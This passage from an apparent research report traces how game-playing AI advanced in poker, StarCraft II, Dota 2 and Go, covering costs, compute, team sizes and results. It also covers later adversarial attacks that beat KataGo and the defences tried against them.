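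In the first round, the program plays rock and loses a point. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 point better, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 points better. The program therefore favours scissors in the second round, loses to rock, and shifts toward paper. After the third loss, the totals are equal and the program has reached the equilibrium. The opponent follows the same rule, but it has won every round, so it has no positive regrets and keeps choosing at random. In real runs, the probabilities usually keep swinging, and only their average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium.

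A poker hand involves a series of decisions, so CFR stores separate regrets for each situation a player can distinguish by the cards they can see and the bets so far. These regrets are called "counterfactual" because the program calculates what each action would have earned if the player had played to reach that situation, then weights the result by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would have allowed it. Reducing the regret in each situation separately is enough to reduce the regret of the whole strategy.

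CFR needs memory in proportion to the number of situations in a game, whereas the best earlier method needed memory in proportion to the square of that number. The largest poker-like game solved had about 4 million situations in 2005 and 38 billion in 2012. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of their 2015 *Science* paper, then describes Cepheus, a program that covered all of heads-up limit hold'em. The team used CFR+, a variant of CFR by Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland. CFR+ never lets a move's total regret fall below zero, so a move that looked bad early on comes back into use as soon as it proves useful. Compression cut the storage from 262 terabytes to under 11.

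The same group measured the exploitability of its earlier limit programs, which gives an unusually clear record of progress. The last column shows how much each program lost to Cepheus.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
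| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 1 | 0 |

From 2007 to 2012, exploitability halved about every 20 months. At that rate, getting from 37 to 1 would have taken almost nine years, but it took two. Cepheus was therefore nearly seven years ahead of the trend, or about three and a half if the trend starts in 2010. No company had entered the field. The last column shows no such jump, because the programs were already losing so little by 2011 that Cepheus arrived roughly on schedule or slightly late. Polaris had narrowly beaten a team of professionals in 2008, six years before Cepheus.

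### Abstraction and solving subgames during play

No-limit poker has far too many situations for a program to visit each one. Programs therefore solved a smaller version of the game, called an *abstraction*, which allowed only certain bets, perhaps multiples of $100, and treated similar hands as identical. The solution, called a *blueprint*, then guided play in the full game.

If a blueprint's abstraction contains only $100 and $200 bets, it includes no specific response to a $150 bet. The program has to round the bet to one of those sizes, and an opponent can exploit the error. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of three leading competition programs from 2014 and 2016 against a simple method designed to find such weaknesses. Each program lost more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

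The remedy was to compute a new, finer strategy for the *subgame*, the part of the game that the players had reached. This is harder in poker than in chess or Go. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second responds. If a program assumes that the second player will choose at random, all three moves look equally good, so the program may always play rock. An opponent who notices will switch to paper. The value of a position therefore depends on how the player behaves in it, so a program can't simply look it up.

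Noam Brown, a doctoral student, and his supervisor Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon. At the start of each subgame, its solver gives the opponent an imaginary choice, for each hand they could hold, between taking what that hand was worth under the blueprint and playing on. The solver then looks for a strategy that makes playing on unattractive. If the blueprint values are accurate, the opponent can't gain from the switch to the new strategy. Libratus repeated the calculation with the exact bet included whenever an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that this reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb/g to 119 on a small form of poker.

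DeepStack, from Alberta and two universities in Prague, solved a subgame at every decision instead of using a blueprint. It usually looked ahead only to the end of the betting round and used a neural network to estimate what each hand was worth beyond that point. The team trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that it had already solved. DeepStack took about three seconds per decision on one graphics card.

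Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six players, also looked only a limited distance ahead, but it didn't need such a network. At the edge of its search, it assumed that every player could choose among four strategies, the blueprint and versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, does badly against at least one of these, so the search avoids it.

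### Results against human players

The table gives the compute used before play. Its cost estimates use a rate of about 1.2 cents per core-hour (one processor core working for an hour), based on Brown and Sandholm's figure of $144 for Pluribus's 12,400 core-hours. DeepStack's total also assumes $1 per hour for each graphics chip.

| | Cepheus | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
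| Game | two-player limit | two-player no-limit | two-player no-limit | six-player no-limit |
| Authors | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Compute | 7.9 million core-hours | 1.5 million core-hours and half a GPU-year | about 15 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours |
| Estimated cost | $92,000 | $22,000 | $174,000 | $144 |
| Opponents | website visitors | 33 professionals | 4 heads-up specialists | 13 professionals, five at a time |
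| Hands | 3.56 million | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Win rate (mbb/g) | 170 | 486 after removing luck | 147 | 48 after removing luck |
| Significance | 95% interval of 165 to 175 | over 20 standard errors above zero | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.028, one-tailed |

The $144 is a 2019 price for spare cloud capacity, so the other estimates are probably low. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, Libratus would have cost $750,000. None of the figures includes salaries.

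Cepheus's win rate is weak evidence of its strength, since most of its visitors left before finishing a single 100-hand match. Its exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g is much better evidence. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because even a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably distinguish an edge of about 1 mbb/g from luck.

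DeepStack won by the largest margin, but not against the strongest opponents. Only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands requested, and the prizes totalled 8,750 Canadian dollars. Moravčík and colleagues used a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards. It reduces the standard deviation by 85 percent, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would. DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm objected that these professionals didn't specialise in heads-up no-limit, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

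Libratus's result is the most convincing. Its four opponents specialised in the game, played for 20 days and shared $200,000, most of it divided according to performance. Libratus beat each of them individually. Each night, it expanded its blueprint by computing responses to as many as three missing bet sizes that the humans had been using.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its main experiment used a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test, as used for DeepStack, would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second experiment, two professionals each played separately against five copies of Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands in total, the copies won by an average of 32 mbb/g (p = 0.014), though the result against one of the professionals, Chris Ferguson, was not significant alone. Together, the experiments make it likely that Pluribus was stronger than its opponents,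 but the margin is uncertain.

### From 15 million core-hours to 12,400

Pluribus used about 1,200 times less computing to prepare than Libratus, according to figures in the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*. Carnegie Mellon University says Pluribus ran on 28 processor cores during play, 50 times fewer than Libratus's 1,400. Communications of the ACM gives a higher total for Libratus, 25 million core-hours, which includes work during the match and overnight. Running 1,400 cores nonstop for 20 days would add less than 0.7 million core-hours, so most of the difference must have come from the overnight work or from another way of counting.

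Pluribus's limited lookahead probably saved the most computation. Libratus could solve a subgame only by continuing to the end of the hand, which took too much computation early on, so it usually played the first two betting rounds from its blueprint, which had to be very detailed for those rounds. Pluribus could search from the second round onward, so its blueprint had to be detailed only for the first round and could be coarse for the rest.

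Brown and Sandholm also improved the self-play. Ordinary CFR weights every iteration equally, so the first one, when the program plays at random, makes up 1/T of the total after T iterations. Early in training, Pluribus used *Linear CFR*, which gives iteration number t a weight of t and so reduces the first iteration's share to 2/(T(T + 1)). After 1,000 iterations, that is about 0.0002 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so early mistakes lose influence sooner. Pluribus also skipped clearly bad actions most of the time, a shortcut similar to one that had tripled Libratus's speed.

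The ratio of 1,200 reflects more than better methods. The two programs played different games, and Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's blueprint small enough for a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, though they expected a finer one to play better.

### How much of the work was industrial

Companies had a small part in this work until Pluribus. IBM gave the DeepStack project a faculty grant, and DeepStack's two lead authors were on leave from IBM's Prague office. Intel and a casino helped sponsor the Libratus match. The large computers were public or shared academic machines. Cepheus and DeepStack used Canadian research clusters, and Libratus ran on Bridges, a Pittsburgh supercomputer funded by the National Science Foundation.

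Facebook joined for the last step, Pluribus. Brown was working at Facebook's AI laboratory as well as at Carnegie Mellon, and the company paid the professionals who played Pluribus, including the $50,000 for the main experiment. But most of the code came from Sandholm's university laboratory. Libratus had also beaten the heads-up specialists more than two years earlier, so Facebook's entry can't explain the main jump in no-limit play.

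In spring 2015, Carnegie Mellon's earlier program Claudico lost to four top professionals by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. The margin was just short of statistical significance, according to Spice and Froelich in *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*. Less than two years later, Libratus, which had two authors and ran on a public supercomputer, won by 147 mbb/g. The difference between the two results is almost 240 mbb/g, nearly five times what professionals consider a good margin.

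Sandholm credited better algorithms, and a test against Baby Tartanian8, the group's winning program from the 2016 competition, supports him. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to it by 8 ± 15 mbb/g, while Libratus with subgame solving won by 63 ± 28 mbb/g. The comparison slightly disadvantages the blueprint, which was coarse in the last two rounds because Libratus never followed it there. Still, without subgame solving, millions of core-hours produced a program about as good as the old one.

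Poker therefore rules out the strict form of the neglect explanation, in which a small field cannot succeed until a company enters it. The timing fits the readiness explanation better, because two small groups succeeded at almost the same time. DeepStack finished its matches in December 2016, and Libratus began playing in January 2017. The two groups had independently developed similar ways of re-solving subgames, and both built on work that Alberta researchers had published in 2014.

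The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form of the neglect explanation. Poker had few researchers by industrial standards, but it had a stable group of about a dozen at Alberta, an annual contest and free access to very large computers. Go programmers working alone had much less. Poker may have advanced quickly because governments already funded much of what DeepMind later supplied in Go.

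A lack of computing power probably did not hold poker back, however. For the 2007 competition, the University of Alberta provided 34 months of computer time, or about 25,000 machine-hours. That is twice the core-hours that Pluribus needed, although processors were slower in 2007 and few machines had as much memory. More machines alone would probably have produced only larger blueprints. The field was missing algorithms, which more researchers might have found earlier.

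## StarCraft II and Dota 2: large teams and large training runs

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with professional leagues, and players in both act continuously instead of taking turns. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command units, sometimes hundreds of them, on a map they can only partly see. Each plays one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building, and each player controls one hero chosen from 117. Small groups using public computers had been enough for poker, but DeepMind and OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, put dozens of people and millions of dollars of computing into these two games.

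### Bots before the laboratories came

Writing bots for the original StarCraft became popular in 2009, when a programming interface let outside software play its expansion, Brood War. According to *StarCraft bots*, a website for bot programmers, the annual AIIDE competition began in 2010, and the CIG competition and the Student StarCraft AI Tournament followed in 2011. *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots*, by Čertický and Churchill, lists the same three as the major contests. The student tournament was open to everyone, and a typical bot seems to have been written by one person or a small university group.

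Most StarCraft bots combined hand-written rules with some search or simulation. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that no StarCraft bot before theirs had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player. The best bots failed even though they could do things no human can, such as issue tens of thousands of commands a minute or view the whole map at once.

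A few companies were already working on the game. Facebook had a rule-based bot, CherryPi, and was replacing its parts one by one with machine learning. In August 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard, which makes StarCraft, released free tools for training programs on StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues (*StarCraft II*, 2017) used these tools to try standard learning methods, which reached novice level on small practice tasks. A year later, a program by Sun and colleagues (*TStarBots*, 2018) beat the game's built-in opponent at a level where it cheats. The program chose among high-level actions that its programmers had written by hand.

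Dota 2 had less research behind it. Valve, the game's maker, provided an interface for scripted bots, and OpenAI wrote one that could beat beginners but not amateurs. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues do not discuss any earlier program that had learned to play the full game.

### AlphaStar: imitation, then a league

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. Blizzard had published anonymous replays, and DeepMind used 971,000 of them, all by players in the top 22 percent. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's policy network the same way, with Go moves instead of game commands. AlphaStar's network also received a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so that it learned many openings. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that human openings are especially useful because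 a program gets little feedback from combat so early in the game.

After more training on 16,000 wins by very strong players, the imitation network had an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, Blizzard's official server. That put it above 84 percent of ranked players before it had trained on its own games.

AlphaStar then improved by playing, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ordinary self-play worked poorly because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that learns to beat its latest version may start losing to older ones. DeepMind therefore trained 12 programs at the same time in a *league* and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents, which brought the total to almost 900 players.

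Only three of the 12 agents, one for each race, were trained to beat every player. Three *main exploiters* were trained to find weaknesses in these main agents, and six *league exploiters* were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. A main exploiter that beat all three main agents in over 70 percent of games restarted from the imitation network, so it kept finding new weaknesses.

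The main agents played half their games against past players, and met the difficult ones more often. If an agent beats opponent B with probability p, it meets B with a probability proportional to

(1 − p)^k,

where a larger k concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Suppose k is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the weakest opponent in about 1 percent of these games and the strongest in 71 percent.

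Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in shorter runs, scored on an Elo scale where a program that never acts gets 0. Without human data, the learner reached only 149, while the built-in "Very Easy" opponent scored 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and imitation followed by self-play that stayed close to human strategies reached 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised this to 1,824. In these tests, the publicly downloadable replays mattered more than the league. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but *AI and Wargaming* (2020), an independent review, stresses that AlphaStar reached its final level only with human demonstrations.

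### OpenAI Five: self-play with a changing network

OpenAI used almost no human data. OpenAI Five started from random play and learned from games against itself, 80 percent of them against the newest version and 20 percent against older ones. Five copies of a network with 159 million weights each controlled one hero and chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. The learning method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017, raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected but limits how much one update can change the program's behaviour.

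With so many steps in a game, the final result shows little about which actions were good. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things like collecting gold and destroying buildings, and a setting called *team spirit* determined how far the heroes shared them. If a hero earns ρ and the team average is m, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τm,

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so m is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the hero who earned the point receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, everyone receives 0.2. OpenAI started at 0.3, which made it easier for each hero to learn basic skills, and later raised the setting to 1 so that only the team's success counted.

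Training lasted ten months, during which Valve kept updating the game and OpenAI kept improving its program. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so the team used a technique it called *surgery*, which fits an old network into a new design without losing its skill. To add units to a layer, for example, OpenAI gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The enlarged network at first behaved exactly like the old one, because the zeros kept the new units from affecting its output, and training then moved the zeros to useful values. OpenAI performed more than 20 surgeries. It switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before playing the world champions.

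### People, chips and cost

| | AlphaStar, final version | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42, including 20 equal main contributors | 25, including 14 who built the five-hero system |
| Main training run | 44 days in 2019 | 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019 |
| AI chips | 384 TPU devices | 980 to 2,976 GPUs |
| Processors running the games | about 50,400 cores | 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs |
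| Estimated cost | $1.6 million to $5.9 million | $5.8 million to $17 million |

AlphaStar's training involved 12 programs, each using 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a total of 405,504 TPU-hours. Vinyals and colleagues describe each TPU as a device with eight cores, the unit that Google rented out as one board. This estimate assumes a price of $2.40 to $8 per TPU-hour, which puts the cost of the TPUs between $1.0 million and $3.2 million. The high price is in line with the $6.50 that Google charged for the previous generation in 2018, and the low price allows for a large discount on capacity that Google could take back at any time. Running the games took about 53 million core-hours on ordinary processors, which adds $0.6 million to $2.7 million at 1.2 to 5 cents per core-hour, the range used for the poker programs.

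OpenAI Five's hardware varied too much for such a direct calculation. Berner and colleagues instead report the computation used to update the network, which had reached 770 petaflop/s-days by the championship match. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second.) They later trained a second system, Rerun, which needed 150 petaflop/s-days and used 512 GPUs for updates over 55 days, or about 676,000 GPU-hours. Scaling up by 770/150 gives about 3.5 million GPU-hours for OpenAI Five, which would cost $1.7 million to $5.2 million at an assumed $0.50 to $1.50 per GPU-hour. Updates made up roughly 30 percent of spending, so the whole run would have cost between $5.8 million and $17 million.

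OpenAI's spending on processors is consistent with this calculation. It spent about as much on processors for running the games as on GPUs for the updates, and Rerun had 100 of these processors for each update GPU. One processor therefore cost about a hundredth as much as a GPU, or 0.5 to 1.5 cents an hour, a range that includes the 1.2 cents that Pluribus's makers paid.

The estimates exclude AlphaStar's earlier versions, failed experiments, and the training OpenAI did before its last complete restart. Salaries may have cost as much as computing. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, AlphaStar's 20 main contributors would have cost $16 million if they worked full time for the two years after the release of the StarCraft II tools. At the same rate, 14 people working for OpenAI's ten months would have cost about $4.7 million.

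### AlphaStar's matches and the argument over fairness

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. MaNa was one of the world's strongest players. TLO normally plays Zerg but played Protoss in this match. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, the only matchup and map DeepMind had trained this version to play.

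The dispute over these matches was about how AlphaStar saw the game and how fast it acted. It received data on all visible units at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The average is a poor guide because a few seconds of very fast, precise control can decide a battle. Korzekwa noted that AlphaStar compares less well with humans if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can.

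DeepMind attributed the wins to better strategy rather than speed or the wider view. As evidence, it cited a new version that had to move a camera and scored almost as well in internal games. MaNa beat a prototype of this version in an exhibition game, but the prototype had trained for only seven days, so this one loss doesn't show that the camera was the cause. DeepMind's later tests suggest that the wider view helped. An imitation network beat the built-in "Elite" opponent in 96 percent of games without the camera restriction and 87 percent with it.

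The final version, which DeepMind tested on Battle.net in 2019, played under much fairer rules. It used a camera, could play all three races, and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. Its average and peak action rates were below those of its human opponents. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (October 2019), TLO said the games felt "very fair", though he had advised the project and was an author of the paper. The limit still allowed very precise clicks, and AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, but DeepMind saw little sign that it exploited this.

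Under these rules, AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. It ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active players on the European server and earned the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races. Roughly 180 players ranked above it, probably including TLO, whose rating was about 6,335. Blizzard's formula for turning ratings into winning chances would give AlphaStar a 46 percent chance against him with Protoss, 31 percent with Terran and 19 percent with Zerg.

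AlphaStar was therefore about as strong as a professional, but not superhuman. Playing anonymously probably made it look stronger than it was, because opponents couldn't study its habits and prepare for them. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five's record

OpenAI Five lost most of its games against top teams in August 2018, then won every professional match that Berner and colleagues list from October onward.

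| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends, one game each | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

The OG match alone is weak evidence, since an equally strong team would win two games in a row a quarter of the time. Twelve straight wins against four teams are much harder to explain by luck. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against the program, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before the real play began. Excluding all abandoned games, the program won 99.0 percent. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once.

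These results are stronger evidence of superhuman play than AlphaStar's, but they come from a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined most of its purchases and the order in which heroes learned abilities. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of humans. It also received all the available information at every step, while human players have to click around to find some of it.

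The small hero pool also simplified the draft, in which teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. There are about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams with 17 heroes, compared with about 2 × 10^16 with 117, and the smaller number let OpenAI calculate a winning chance for every pair in advance. Professionals lost much of the advantage they had gained from years of learning the full game. OpenAI found that training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20 percent, so the main obstacle to a larger pool might have been the cost of more training. However, that test ended while the system was still far below professional strength.

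### What the budgets bought

Progress in StarCraft clearly sped up after DeepMind entered. Bots had competed for eight years without reaching the level of strong casual players, while DeepMind's agents went from novice play on small tasks to beating a professional in 16 months. AlphaStar's lead over the earlier trend can't be calculated, because most of the older bots played Brood War and no common rating connects them to AlphaStar. Dota 2 has no earlier trend to measure against.

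The neglect explanation fits Dota 2 better than poker. Berner and colleagues credit their results to existing learning methods used at a much larger scale, and any university could have used the main method. Other groups lacked thousands of chips and the engineers to run them. In StarCraft, money was less clearly what other groups lacked. Facebook was also working on the game, and DeepMind found that even self-play against all past versions didn't produce strong players. It needed human data and the league as well.

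AlphaStar reached the top 0.5 percent of players after 27 days of league play and the top 0.15 percent after 44 days. By the estimate above, the first 27 days cost about $1.0 million to $3.6 million, and the last 17 cost $0.6 million to $2.3 million. A team with a smaller budget could therefore have produced a very strong player if it had known what to build.

OpenAI's Rerun is the best evidence of the value of knowing how to train the system. The team trained this new version of OpenAI Five from scratch with the final settings, using a fifth of the original computing at a cost of about $1.1 million to $3.4 million. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98 percent of games. OpenAI Five had cost five times as much partly because the team was still working out how to train it.

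Some of the money only made training faster. OpenAI found that early in training, eight times as much hardware made progress about 2.5 times faster. Berner and colleagues estimated that with an eighth of the machines, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two, though they suspected it would take longer. At five months, the cost would have fallen to about $0.4 million to $1.1 million. If eight times the hardware gave a full eightfold speedup later in training, the smaller cluster would have needed about 15 months and saved nothing.

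Libratus used public computing worth an estimated $174,000 to $750,000, and AlphaStar's final run cost eight or nine times as much at matching prices. A small team with a generous supercomputer grant might have managed a slow version of Rerun or a shorter AlphaStar run. But in 2018 no small team had the finished training method, and the trial and error needed to find it would have been much harder to pay for than the final run. Later work such as *TStarBot-X* (2020) looked for more efficient ways to train a league.

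## What became of the game projects after the laboratories stopped

DeepMind and OpenAI stopped entering their game programs in matches soon after their best-known wins. They published much about how the programs worked but did not release the strongest versions, which limits what others can learn about them.

AlphaGo was the first of these projects to stop. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced on 27 May 2017, at the end of the event in Wuzhen, China, where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, that the program would play no more matches. The team would turn to general algorithms that might one day help scientists find cures or save energy. DeepMind began releasing 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and promised a teaching tool and one last paper. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would use the paper to build strong Go programs.

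OpenAI retired OpenAI Five "as a competitor" on 15 April 2019, two days after the program beat the world champions (OpenAI, 2019). It let the public play against the program for four more days that month and said it would continue using Dota 2 for research.

The end of the AlphaStar project is harder to date. The closest thing to a closing statement is a report in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (30 October 2019) that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar couldn't beat the best player in the world. Two days later, visitors to Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, could play against the program, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*.

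| Program | Last public play | Main releases | What the laboratory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | May 2017 | papers and 50 self-play games | the program and its trained networks |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | a technical paper | the trained networks |
| AlphaStar | November 2019 | a paper and replays of its online games; in 2023, code and an agent trained by imitation | the league-trained agents |

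*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the 2023 release, lists the network design, the data tools and an agent trained on human games. The list does not include the agents that reached Grandmaster through league play.

### What the last matches left open

When a project stops, its measured progress stops too, even if the program was still improving. AlphaStar had a less than even chance of beating TLO, according to its published ratings, and it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher in Canada, told Scientific American that it was the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

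Within days of that story, AlphaStar reportedly beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. The score comes from a StarCraft fan forum, where necrosexy (2019) quoted another user, sneakyfox, who had linked to tweets by TLO. Even if the score is right, a player only as strong as Serral would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time. It therefore remains uncertain whether AlphaStar had passed the best human players or was lucky, which a longer series could have shown.

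The problem is milder in Go. AlphaGo Zero appeared after AlphaGo retired and never played a professional in public, so the last two years of its estimated 11-year lead over the trend are based only on games between programs.

In Dota 2, the main gap is the restricted choice of heroes. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes and reached about the 95th percentile of human players. The program was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the championship match, so OpenAI went back to 17 heroes. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that new heroes needed more time to catch up with the old ones, and it thought these problems were solvable. But the technical paper that Berner and colleagues published in December still describes a 17-hero program, and no public match tested the method with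 all 117. The failed attempt at 25 also makes OpenAI's early test with 80 heroes less encouraging.

DeepMind lifted most of AlphaStar's restrictions before it stopped work on the project, but the program still read the game as numbers rather than as a picture. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO said that AlphaStar might detect that it had 32 units to its opponent's 31, where a person would have to guess. He considered such cases marginal. An outsider would need to run AlphaStar with a different interface to check whether he was right.

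### How outsiders found a hole in KataGo

A few days of public play are a weak test for hidden faults. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, for three years without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting a flaw that lets a poor player beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the flaw by training a second program to look for weaknesses (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

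Wang and colleagues modified ordinary self-play to train their program, the *adversary*. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with a random network and would have lost every game to the full program, so they started it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it on to later versions and then to versions that searched more deeply. The method required early copies of KataGo, which its developers had published, and the ability to run its network on any position, but not access to the network's weights.

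The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Training took about 20 GPU-days, or $250 to $730 at the hourly prices assumed for OpenAI Five. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

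They repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 *visits* (steps of the tree search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The adversary used 2,223 GPU-days of training, about 14 percent of KataGo's total. That would cost $27,000 to $80,000 at the same prices, well within a university group's budget. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind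 spot rather than by playing better Go.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, he won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other players have since used the attack against several Go programs, including FineArt, a closed program from Tencent.

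So an attacker who knows the trick doesn't need an open program, but finding it took many games against a program the attacker could run freely. The laboratories could have searched for such weaknesses themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack on a private copy of AlphaZero by a group that included Julian Schrittwieser, a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper. The attack won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. AlphaGo Zero probably has similar weaknesses, because DeepMind trained it in much the same way. This is less certain for the version that beat Lee Sedol, because it learned partly from human games and still used playouts.

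### Attempts to close it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2023, using a slight variation of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual kind of network with a *vision transformer*. The usual kind builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a local view might cause the failure on large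 rings. The transformer program reached roughly top human strength and won two of three games against professionals.

The table shows how each defended program did against an attacker trained specially to beat it.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
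| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. An attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games against a December 2023 network at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find attacks might eventually produce a program that resists them all.

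With the network design mostly ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions it misjudges. AlphaStar would be a good test of this idea, because its league included programs trained to look for weaknesses in the main agents. But outsiders can't run those agents, so they can't train an adversary against them. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues name training with many different opponents as a possible remedy.

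Mathieu and colleagues measure the robustness of the StarCraft agents in their 2023 release by each agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents. An agent that does well on this measure could still lose to an opponent outside the set, as KataGo did when it learned to beat every attacker it had met and then lost to a new one. Poker researchers had a stronger measure, because they could calculate how much Cepheus would lose to a perfect opponent.

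### StarCraft II after AlphaStar

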